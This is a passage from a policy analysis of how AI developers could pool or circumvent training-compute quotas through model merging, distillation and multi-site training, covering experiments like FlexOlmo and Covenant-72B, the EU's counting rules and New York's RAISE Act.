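A larger test started from a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers added a maths expert and a code expert, and compared the result with OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary model that continued from the same point with the same training compute. The merged model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2. It scored 8.4 points higher on maths but only 1.5 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the two models tied on a set of nine multiple-choice tests. The merged model needed 2.5 times as much compute to answer a question.

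Kumaresan's equal-compute test gave an even closer result. Three specialist models, one each for code, science and fiction, trained for 2,000 steps each, and a single model trained on the mixed data for 6,000. The model fused from the three specialists had a prediction error 0.47% lower than the single model's with 410 million weights per specialist, and 0.34% lower with a billion. The runs were very short, at about 8 million tokens per specialist. The fused model also runs all three specialists on every token.

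### Larger models and commercial use

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied weight averaging and three related methods on a much larger scale. They built 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, using specialists in maths, science and code that shared a base. They fitted the average prediction error to the formula

error = floor(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

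where N is the size of the base model, k is the number of specialists, A(N) sets how much adding specialists can help, and b is a small correction. If b is close to zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80% of the error above the floor, and five more remove only another 10%. In their measurements, five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine.

This formula limits how much an evader can gain by averaging models from more firms. Adding firms brings the error closer to the floor, but lowering the floor requires a larger base model. With nine specialists, the error was 42% lower at 32 billion weights than at 0.5 billion.

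Wang and colleagues also report that merging approaches the performance of one model fine-tuned on all the tasks and uses "negligible" GPU-hours. That must count only the merging step, since the specialists had to be trained first. *Expert Merging* (2025), which learns how much weight to give each layer of each specialist, sometimes did better than training on the mixed data.

Companies already sell or use models built from merged specialists. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes one with 560 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Meituan. Meituan used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to train separate specialists in science and maths, in code, and in the use of software tools. It then merged them and trained the merged model further on general tasks. When Meituan had mixed the subjects in a single run, answers from different subjects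 differed so much that training on one subject often harmed performance in another. The merged model was nearly as good as each specialist in that specialist's subject.

*Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model from the Canadian company Cohere that also combines specialists. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal model, which was built from three specialists because training on all the goals at once had consistently weakened instruction following. But merging models after reinforcement learning is still difficult. In *ResMerge*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest changes in each specialist are also the most likely to conflict sharply with those in the others.

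These products show that merging works in large models, but each company merged its specialist models late, after one long shared run. That approach suits a company that already has enough quota to train the base model. The products are weaker evidence that merging would work for a group that wants to divide most of the training.

### Five specialists from one base

Suppose the first firm uses half its quota, 5×10^25 FLOP, to train a base model and the other half to train a specialist. The other four firms each use 10^26 FLOP to train a specialist in a different field. Together the five firms use 5×10^26 FLOP, but no firm exceeds its quota under a rule that counts only its own compute. The base model has to be trained before the specialists, so each firm would need more than 8,000 H100s to finish within the year.

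If the results of the small experiments hold at larger scale, the merged model should be about as good, on average across the five fields, as a model trained in a single 5×10^26 run. The efficiency would be close to 100%, and five firms would be enough.

On hard problems in one field, the merged model could fall well short of a model trained in a single run. Each of the four full-quota specialists receives 1.5×10^26 FLOP of training, including the base. A single run with the same overall proportions would use 5×10^25 FLOP on the base and 9×10^25 on each field. The specialist therefore gets slightly more training in its own field but lacks the 3.6×10^26 FLOP that the single run uses on the other four. How much this hurts performance depends on how much training in one field helps in another.

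Let t be the value of an operation spent on another field, relative to one spent on the field itself. A single run of X operations would put 10% into the base, 18% into the field and 72% into other fields. It matches the specialist when

X = 1.5×10^26 / (0.28 + 0.72t).

If training in other fields doesn't help (t = 0), the specialist is as good in its own field as a model trained in a single run of 5.4×10^26 operations. The equivalent single run falls to 3.3×10^26 if t is 0.25 and to 2.3×10^26 if t is 0.5. If every operation helps equally, whichever field it is used in, the equivalent run is 1.5×10^26, an efficiency of 30%.

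The experiments give mixed evidence on t. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' maths specialist improved from 12.8 to 25.0 on one coding test but fell from 58.5 to 37.1 on a trivia test. In Kumaresan's test, the single model predicted fiction better than the fiction specialist but was worse at code and science. A router can recover some of the loss by using several experts on one problem. In FlexOlmo's four-expert test, the public model averaged 68.4 on the nine multiple-choice tests and no specialist beat it, but the merged model scored 71.0.

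For difficult work in one field, a reasonable guess is about 3×10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to the 60% efficiency used in earlier examples. No experiment tests this directly. The larger FlexOlmo comparison used about 1.7×10^23 FLOP in total, of which only about 6×10^21 went to the separately trained part. The separately trained part in the example would be roughly 70,000 times larger.

The base model would also take an unusually small share of the training, only 10%. It took about three quarters of the total compute in Branch-Train-MiX and more than 95% of the tokens in the larger FlexOlmo test. Li and colleagues found that 10% was enough for averaging the models' predictions, though not ideal. A single firm could raise the share to 20% by using its whole quota on the base. To raise it further, the group would have to pass the base from firm to firm or start from an open-weight model that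 someone else had trained.

Adding firms doesn't compensate for low efficiency in the way the formula n ≥ D/(e × Q) implies. A sixth firm's law model may do nothing to improve the chemistry model, so the group could keep adding firms and never get a chemistry model as good as one trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. Merging is therefore a bigger threat to a quota meant to stop companies from dominating many markets at once than to one meant to limit how good a model can get at, say, designing pathogens. The second kind of quota has a different weakness, because any licensee can concentrate its own 10^26 FLOP on one dangerous subject.

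Merging also moves some of the compute from training to use. If the group runs all five specialists on every token, each answer takes about five times as much compute as an answer from one of them. A training quota doesn't count this compute, but a company with many customers would pay noticeably more to serve them.

### What to count for the merged model

A regulator could count the compute used in the merging step alone, in the training history of the largest parent model, or in the training of all the parents. The merging step is a poor measure because its compute depends on the technique and hardly at all on how much training went into the model. Averaging the weights of five models takes almost no compute, while the joint training stage in Branch-Train-MiX took a lot.

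The largest parent is a better measure, but it fails when the firms plan around it. Suppose a full-history rule already counts the base against every firm that trains it further. The first firm spends 5×10^25 on the base, and all five firms have 5×10^25 left for their specialists. Each specialist's history is exactly 10^26, so the specialists and their largest parent all comply. But the group has used 3×10^26 on the merged model. With n firms, a quota of Q and a base of B, the total is

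n × Q − (n − 1) × B.

If the base uses only 10^25, five firms can reach a combined 4.6×10^26. The full-history rule that stopped the relay limits a merge much less, because the specialists train in parallel and one specialist's compute doesn't count toward another's total.

The table shows the compute that would be counted for the merged model under each method, in units of 10^26 FLOP. Figures that include the parent models' compute leave out the merging step.

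| Counting method | Specialists under an own-compute rule | Specialists under a full-history rule |
|---|---|---|
| Merging step alone, by averaging | about 0 | about 0 |
| Largest parent | 1.5 | 1 |
| All parents, shared base once | 5 | 3 |
| All parents, shared base each time | 7 | 5 |

Adding each parent's additional training to the shared base, counted once, gives the compute that went into the merged model. Adding up the parents' full histories would count the base five times. If the regulator counts the first total against whichever firm merges the specialists, the group exceeds the quota in both columns.

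Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that merges or averages model weights should also count the compute used to train the original models. Suppose five firms start from a shared base model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, and each uses another 4×10^24 to train its own specialist. Each specialist totals 9×10^24, below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the merged model totals 2.5×10^25, above it. This total counts the shared base once, which is the most natural reading of "cumulative" compute, though the guidelines don't specify how to treat a shared base.

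The instruction on merged weights applies to the cumulative count for systemic risk. For smaller models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's weights, so it is unclear whether the parents' training counts toward the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models. The one-third test for modifiers is also hard to apply to a merge. The merging step uses far less than a third of any parent's compute, but training the other four parents used far more than a third in total.

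The rule is even harder to apply when firms average predictions, because they never combine any weights. Five firms could keep their models on their own servers while a sixth company sends each question to all of them and averages the probabilities. The European Commission's general principle is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but applying it here requires first deciding that the five models are one model. A quota law could settle this by treating models as one when a service regularly combines their outputs token by token.

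### Records and lawful merging

An averaged file contains no list of its parents, so the regulator would need the same written record as for a relay. Li and colleagues built their 64 specialists in four batches and started later specialists from averages of earlier ones, so a family tree can become complicated. The regulator can handle this by numbering every leg in the tree and counting each one once in the total. An auditor who has the parents and the recipe can easily check a merge by repeating the average, which takes little compute, and comparing the result with the declared model.

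Counting each leg once would also protect ordinary research. Cohere's engineers trained the code specialist for Command A two or three times with different random seeds and averaged the results to get a better starting point for further training. A quota already counts those runs, and counting them again after the merge would penalise the company for routine quality control. Wang and colleagues made thousands of merged models from a small set of specialists. If a regulator counted the specialists' training compute again for every merge, the group's total would be thousands of times the compute it used.

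The rule is harder on independent contributors, who may have no common owner and no interest in building a frontier model. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo partly for hospitals and banks that cannot legally pool their records, and an owner can later withdraw its data by removing the expert trained on it. Kumaresan combined specialist models for Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code. Perplexity on Yoruba, which the base model handled very badly, fell from 41.9 to 7.7.

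Suppose five hospitals each add 10^22 FLOP to an open model that took 4×10^25 FLOP to train. If the regulator counts the base model each time, the merged model's total is 2×10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the quota. If it counts the base once, the total is just over 4×10^25 FLOP, which is legal but leaves the merging hospital less than 60% of its quota. Excluding open weights up to a fixed amount of past compute would reduce the count to 5×10^22 FLOP. A small allowance for each parent model would also spare the hospitals the paperwork, but it would need a limit on the total, or a developer could split its work into hundreds of tiny specialist models.

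## Distilling one model into another: New York's deleted clause and the Chinese distillation dispute

Firms that merge their models have to share weights or run the models side by side. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and those outputs can be ordinary text. A full-history rule counts the compute behind any weights a firm takes over, but a firm that trained a new model on an old one's answers would take over no weights, so the new model's compute count would start at zero.

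How much a developer gains by distilling a model depends on how much compute distillation saves and whether the student can become better than its teacher.

### Three ways to train a student

In the simplest method, the student trains on the teacher's written outputs as it would on any other text. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described this to the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Anyone who can use the teacher, including a paying customer, can collect these outputs.

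A second method uses the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%, but its written answer shows only "Canberra". A student that sees the percentages gets more information from each token. Training reduces the gap

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The gap is zero when the two agree everywhere. Commercial services usually withhold these probabilities or reveal only a few of them, so this method mostly suits developers who have the teacher's weights.

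In the third method, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades each token. The grade is log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the grade is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token again. This gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get from training only on the teacher's answers.

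### How much compute a student saves

The best-known figures come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it used its 671-billion-weight reasoning model to produce about 800,000 training examples and trained six smaller open models on them. A student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard maths competition, compared with 79.8% for the teacher. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, instead of on the teacher's examples, solved 47.0%.

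If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, this training took about 1.5×10^21 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. But the student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so the student's total training compute was at least as large as its teacher's. Distillation replaced the last stage of the student's training but didn't reduce the compute used in the first.

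Alibaba's own comparison also concerns the last stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-weight model that had already trained on teachers' written answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the same competition from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Having a larger teacher grade the student's attempts instead raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Neither GPU-hour figure includes the teacher's training.

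Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did include it in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which covers models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They found that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will be used for several students, and if the student isn't trained for too long. A developer that has to train a teacher for just one student would get a better model by spending all the compute on the student.

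So training a private teacher model for a single student usually wastes compute. A developer under a quota can still benefit from it, but only if the regulator doesn't count the teacher's compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos advise regulators to assume that distillation can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. They note that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure savings. Part of the estimate is based on model size, such as students a seventh or a tenth as large as their teachers. In the one direct comparison they plot, distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which is a 2.5-fold saving.

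Distillation can also combine specialists. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes training separate teachers for different subjects, mostly by reinforcement learning, and having each grade a single student's attempts in its own subject. This produces one model of ordinary size. Distilling merged specialists this way would avoid having to run them all on every token.

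### When a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher can't learn what the teacher can't do, and it also copies the teacher's errors. Small students usually perform somewhat worse than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a teacher can be too strong for a student, which then performs worse than it would have with a weaker teacher.

A student model can outperform its teacher if its training draws on more than that teacher's unfiltered answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain maths problem 40% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the developer checks the answers and keeps only the correct ones, the student trains on more accurate answers than the teacher gives on average. This works in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result, but much less well for legal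 advice. A student trained on several teachers can also become better overall than any one of them.

The developer can also keep training after the student has caught up, though surpassing the teacher takes more compute than matching it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which reusing an earlier reinforcement-learning agent cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5.

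A chain of firms could use this to replace the relay. Each firm distils the previous firm's model and spends the rest of its quota on improving the student. Let c be the saving, so that matching a model worth X takes X/c. If further training then adds to the student's equivalent compute at the normal rate, and generating the data is free, the model after n firms is worth

c × Q × (1 − (1 − 1/c)^n).

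With a tenfold saving, seven firms with quotas of 10^26 FLOP could produce the 5×10^26 model that five could produce by passing weights. With a saving of 2.5 times, the chain can never exceed 2.5×10^26, however many firms join, because catching up eventually uses each new firm's whole quota. Whether this route can work at all therefore depends on whether the saving is closer to 2.5 or 10 times, and the published experiments are too small to settle that.

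### The clause New York passed and then removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, $5 million buys roughly 2 to 4×10^24 FLOP.

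An earlier version of the bill had no $5 million minimum. A commenter on a post by the AI writer Zvi explained why the bill needed one. A hedge fund might spend $100 million on specialized models and separately have an intern distil a very large open model for a few hundred dollars. Without the minimum, the intern's model would count as a frontier model.

Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that the clause was meant to ensure the law covered companies like DeepSeek. It probably would not have covered DeepSeek's early models. The clause applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, and Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. The act also placed its duties only on "large developers" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose student models cost $6 million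 each would have had to train 17 of them to pass that threshold.

The definitions left other gaps. Compute cost covered only the final training run, so the costs of training the teacher and generating the data did not count toward the $5 million. Distillation meant "supervised learning" that produced a smaller model with similar abilities. A student as large as its teacher fell outside that wording, and a developer whose teacher graded the student's attempts could have argued that this was reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning.

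Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to California's SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on compute cost, which would have covered Chinese companies with little revenue.

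The amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, also removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it was signed, so the clause may technically have been in effect for eight days.

Nobody involved seems to have given a public reason for dropping this clause in particular. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) presents the alignment with California as her answer to that complaint. The complaint would fit the distillation clause, which didn't define "similar or equivalent capabilities", but she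 made it about the whole bill.

The negotiations were private, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists took advantage of this. One of Transformer's unnamed sources said of the deletion, "They just let China off the hook." The most likely explanation is that California's text had no distillation clause and the legislators used their bargaining power on other things.

The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in later modifications to the model. A student trained from random weights is not a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's compute is not counted. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the new office may consider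 additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask developers to name the teacher models they used, but it would have trouble extending the definition of a frontier model by regulation.

### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

While New York was dropping its clause, distillation was becoming a foreign policy issue. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the allegation to Congress in February 2026, and Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories the same month.

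Toner considers Anthropic's description the most detailed. It attributes more than 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 670 interactions per account, which would not be unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic had to group the accounts to see the scale of the activity, and a quota regulator would have to do the same with split cloud accounts.

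The American government took up the accusation in April. Just Security describes a memo from the White House science office that called distillation attacks "acts of malicious exploitation". It also reports that the State Department told diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies. The department reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing as well.

Developers everywhere distil their own models, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, despite terms that restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

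Distillation's contribution to the Chinese companies' progress is harder to determine. The Institute for Progress argues that distillation spares them much of the costly reinforcement learning behind American models. The think tank puts the American lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven more. That estimate is hard to check, and the companies that supplied it would benefit from action against their competitors.

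Sixteen million interactions is certainly enough to matter, since it is twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own students. But those students also show the limits of the explanation, because they learned from a Chinese teacher and started from base models that were already trained. The Institute for Progress itself argues that a small student gets less out of a large American teacher, so export controls on chips also reduce the benefit of distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that DeepSeek's V4 likely relied on distillation, but that DeepSeek also reportedly trained it on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Distillation is therefore probably one factor among several, though no one seems to have published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs.

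Congress has so far looked to sanctions. H.R. 8283, a House bill from April, would create a public list of companies that extract American models and authorize penalties against them, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls it a strong starting point but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in August, also targets foreign extraction.

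A compute quota would do little here, even if China had one. Suppose each of the 16 million interactions produced 2,000 tokens from a model with a trillion weights. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the whole campaign would have used about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example quota. Limits on who may use the teacher model would be a more direct remedy.

### Three ways to count

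For licensees under the same per-developer quota, the regulator has to decide how much of the compute behind a student model to count against the quota. Suppose the quota is 10^26 FLOP. One firm uses 9×10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^25 to generate data. A second firm uses 2×10^25 to train a student on that data.

| What the regulator charges for the student | FLOP charged | Second firm's remaining quota |
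|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Student and generated data | 3×10^25 | 7×10^25 |
| Everything upstream | 1.2×10^26 | None (2×10^25 over) |

A teacher with a trillion weights could write about 5 trillion tokens for 10^25 FLOP, which would be distillation on a very large scale. Stored as text, those tokens would take up about 20 terabytes, far below the 2,000 terabytes at which the traffic check in the earlier example would link two firms. If the teacher also sent its full probabilities over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for each token it wrote, they would take up about a million terabytes, and a regulator would be much more likely to notice the transfer.

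Casper and colleagues favour the last row when the teacher is part of the developer's own project. They argue that training a teacher and creating data are integral to the student's development, even though neither changes the student's weights. If the count leaves out these stages, developers have a reason to move as much work as possible into them. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending a count that covers only end-to-end training.

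Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the R1 model that helped to train it. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. DeepSeek has since said that training R1 cost about $294,000, not counting the V3 base that the two models share. If the R1 model that helped to train V3 cost about that much, the omission was small. The argument about incentives still holds, because a developer under a quota would have a reason to make the omitted part large.

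Pistillo and Villalobos identify a more deliberate version, in which a developer trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below. This is a weakness in a law that covers only released models, but a quota on all of a licensee's training would count the hidden teacher. If one firm did all the work in the table, its training alone would total 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which would exceed the quota even without a rule on distillation.

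They propose two remedies, and neither fits the example well. One would regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, but the teacher here stays below 10^26. The other would divide the threshold by the factor of compute saved. With a tenfold saving, the student's 2×10^25 would count as 2×10^26, twice the quota, even though the student may be no better than a 9×10^25 teacher. With a saving of 2.5 times, it would count as 5×10^25 and comply. A multiplier this crude is acceptable in a reporting law, but it shouldn't be the basis for forbidding a model under a quota.

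The European Union comes closest to the middle row. Recital 111 of its AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, counts synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. A student model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP on data that took 3×10^24 FLOP to generate would therefore total 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos find that the Act does not address model reuse, so the compute used to train the teacher probably does not count toward the student's total. However, the recital covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which could include training the teacher. That wording fits a teacher built only to train one student fairly well, but not one that already serves paying customers.

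The European Commission does not count compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, so publishing the dataset might bring the student model's counted compute back to 8×10^24 FLOP, but it would also give the data to every competitor. A quota could close this gap by counting a developer's own recent releases, as Casper and colleagues suggest for open models.

Counting everything upstream counts the same compute repeatedly when one teacher has many students. Suppose ten independent firms each train a 2×10^25 FLOP student on the same data. The teacher, the data and the ten students take 3×10^26 FLOP in all. If the regulator counts the teacher's developer's own work against its quota, and counts each student plus everything upstream against the quota of the firm that trained it, the total is 1.3×10^27 FLOP, more than four times the compute used. All ten student firms would also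 exceed their quotas.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would make the totals match. Each firm would then count a tenth of the compute for the teacher and the data, or 10^25, plus 2×10^25 for its student. However, a group could lower the count for the student it cares about by training extra students with little compute, and every firm's count would change whenever someone else used the teacher.

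### Whose teacher it is

A regulator can more simply count each operation once and check who controls the teacher. If the two firms in the example share an owner, an attribution rule already adds their use together, so the group has used 1.2×10^26 FLOP against a single quota of 10^26. The regulator needs to know who owns the firms, but not whether distillation took place. New York's amended act offers a precedent, since it will require privately held large developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more.

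A rival's public model is different because the rival built it to sell to everyone, and the regulator has already counted its training against the rival's quota. Counting that training again for each customer that trains on the model's answers would let one developer's large model use up its competitors' quotas. The compute for training the student and generating the data should count against the customer's quota. Otherwise, a quota on training would treat the rival's data generation as ordinary customer service and count it against nobody.

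The customer won't know exactly how much compute its queries took. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of computing. If a firm paid $10 million for a teacher's answers and an H100 costs $2 an hour, generating them took at most about 7×10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed and the seller didn't lose money. An auditor can also check the invoice. If the teacher is an open-weight model that the firm runs on its own chips, the meter records the data generation directly.

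Two firms with no common owner could still agree that one will train a teacher mainly for the other's benefit. The terms of supply would be the best evidence. An ordinary customer can't get a rival's full probabilities, the use of an unreleased model, or trillions of tokens at a nominal price. A firm that receives any of these should have to count the teacher's training as a partner's work, unless it can show an independent commercial reason. This rule would also cover the three laboratories that openly pool their quotas if they distilled their models into one, so a drafter who wants to allow such projects would have to exempt them explicitly.

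All of this requires a record of the student's training data, because a file of weights doesn't include a list of the model's teachers. The record should list each teacher, its owner, the number of tokens it produced or graded, and the method. The rule also needs a minimum volume of teacher output. The public web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new language model learns something from older ones, so without a minimum, nearly every developer would have nearly every other developer's models counted against its quota.

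## Training across many sites: Covenant-72B and estimates for larger runs

Firms that merge or distil models train them separately first. A developer can also split one ordinary training run among several sites, but this doesn't by itself evade a per-developer quota. If the developer in the running example keeps 1,600 H100s busy at each of five sites for a year, each site performs 2×10^25 FLOP. The regulator adds these up to 10^26 FLOP, which uses the whole quota.

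Spreading a run over several sites evades the quota only if the law counts compute by site or by cluster, or if the regulator doesn't know about some of the sites. Drafters can prevent the first by applying the quota to all the compute a licensee uses, wherever the machines are. Unknown sites are a harder problem, and how much they matter depends on how good a model a developer can train on scattered machines and how many machines it can hide from the regulator.

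People often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably. Here, distributed training means one organization training a model at several sites, and decentralized training means training a model on machines owned by many independent participants.

### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary data-parallel training averages updates after every step, which is impractical over a household internet connection. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The run needs about 235,000 updates, and each would take eight days to send.

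DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges much rarer. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round and sends these changes.
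4. The sites average the changes and apply the result to the starting weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site loads the new weights and begins the next round.

Suppose a weight starts the round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 1.06 and 1.02. The average change is 0.04, so the new value is 1.04, or slightly more if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. Model merging uses the same averaging, but here the sites repeat it throughout the run, so their copies never drift far apart. The sites can therefore divide a general dataset at random. When Li and colleagues tried that with a single merge, the result was worse than ordinary training.

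Sites that synchronize every 500 steps exchange a five-hundredth as much data as sites that synchronize after every step, and the original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss of quality. Later versions also shrink the messages by rounding the changes or sending only the largest ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A coordinating computer combines the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If one site fails, the rest continue, so an inspector who shut down a single site would not stop the run.

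The cost in quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reads earlier experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, the efficiency with n sites is about

e(n) = n^(−0.195),

or 73% for five sites, 67% for eight and 17% for 10,000. Google's newer results look better. With eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. In one test with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, the DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text tasks and the ordinary model 70.1. Test scores may be too coarse to reveal a modest loss of compute, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

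DiLoCo is probably the best way for five affiliated firms, each with a licence and a data centre, to build one model within a year. All five can train the same general model at once, whereas in a relay they have to take turns, and merged specialists may be weaker on hard problems in a single field. At Epoch AI's rate of loss, five firms would get the equivalent of 3.7×10^26 FLOP, and it would take eight to reach 5×10^26. If Google's results hold for much larger models, five might be enough. The remedy is the same attribution rule that covers affiliates who train in any other way.

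### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest decentralized run with published results. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Rahman estimates its compute at 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of the example quota.

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined during the run. An average round had about 17 contributors, and no round had more than 20. They took part through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying computing power.

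Because the participants were strangers, a validator program had to check their work. It measured whether a participant's changes reduced the model's error on a small sample of data. It also checked whether the changes helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, because changes copied from another participant would not.

In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralized model with 10 billion weights. Covenant's participants sent only one in every 64 changes, rounded to two bits, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This made each message 146 times smaller. With the same compression, a site training the two-trillion-weight model from the earlier cloud example would send about 900 terabytes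 over 500,000 steps, less than half the 2,000 terabytes at which the traffic check would link two accounts.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so Covenant-72B reached a similar level with less than 60% of the compute. This doesn't show that decentralized training is more efficient, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models used different data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Nobody trained a matching model in an ordinary data centre, so Covenant-72B's relative efficiency is unknown. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Import AI, calls it a model that users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a little old-fashioned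 now.

A quota regulator would have trouble deciding whose compute this was. An eight-chip machine can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, or 0.2% of the example quota, so a typical participant is far below the limit. The sensible choice is to count the whole run against the organization that coordinated it, and the European Commission takes a similar view of consortia. Here that organization is Covenant AI, which designed the model, selected the data and set the rules for accepting contributions. The regulator would still struggle to identify the participants, because the blockchain records only account numbers, which can change hands. The figure of 70 is a minimum for the same reason.

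The regulator must also decide whether to count rejected work. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted changes from about 17. If the published figure covers only accepted work, the machines performed about 7×10^23 FLOP in total. A quota on operations would count all of it, which is fair, since failed experiments in a developer's own data centre would count too.

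No later decentralized run seems to have used more compute than Covenant-72B, although some projects have bigger headline numbers. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights, split among single chips in five American data centres. Its makers trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens before stopping to save money, using about 7×10^20 FLOP, a seven-hundredth of Covenant's total.

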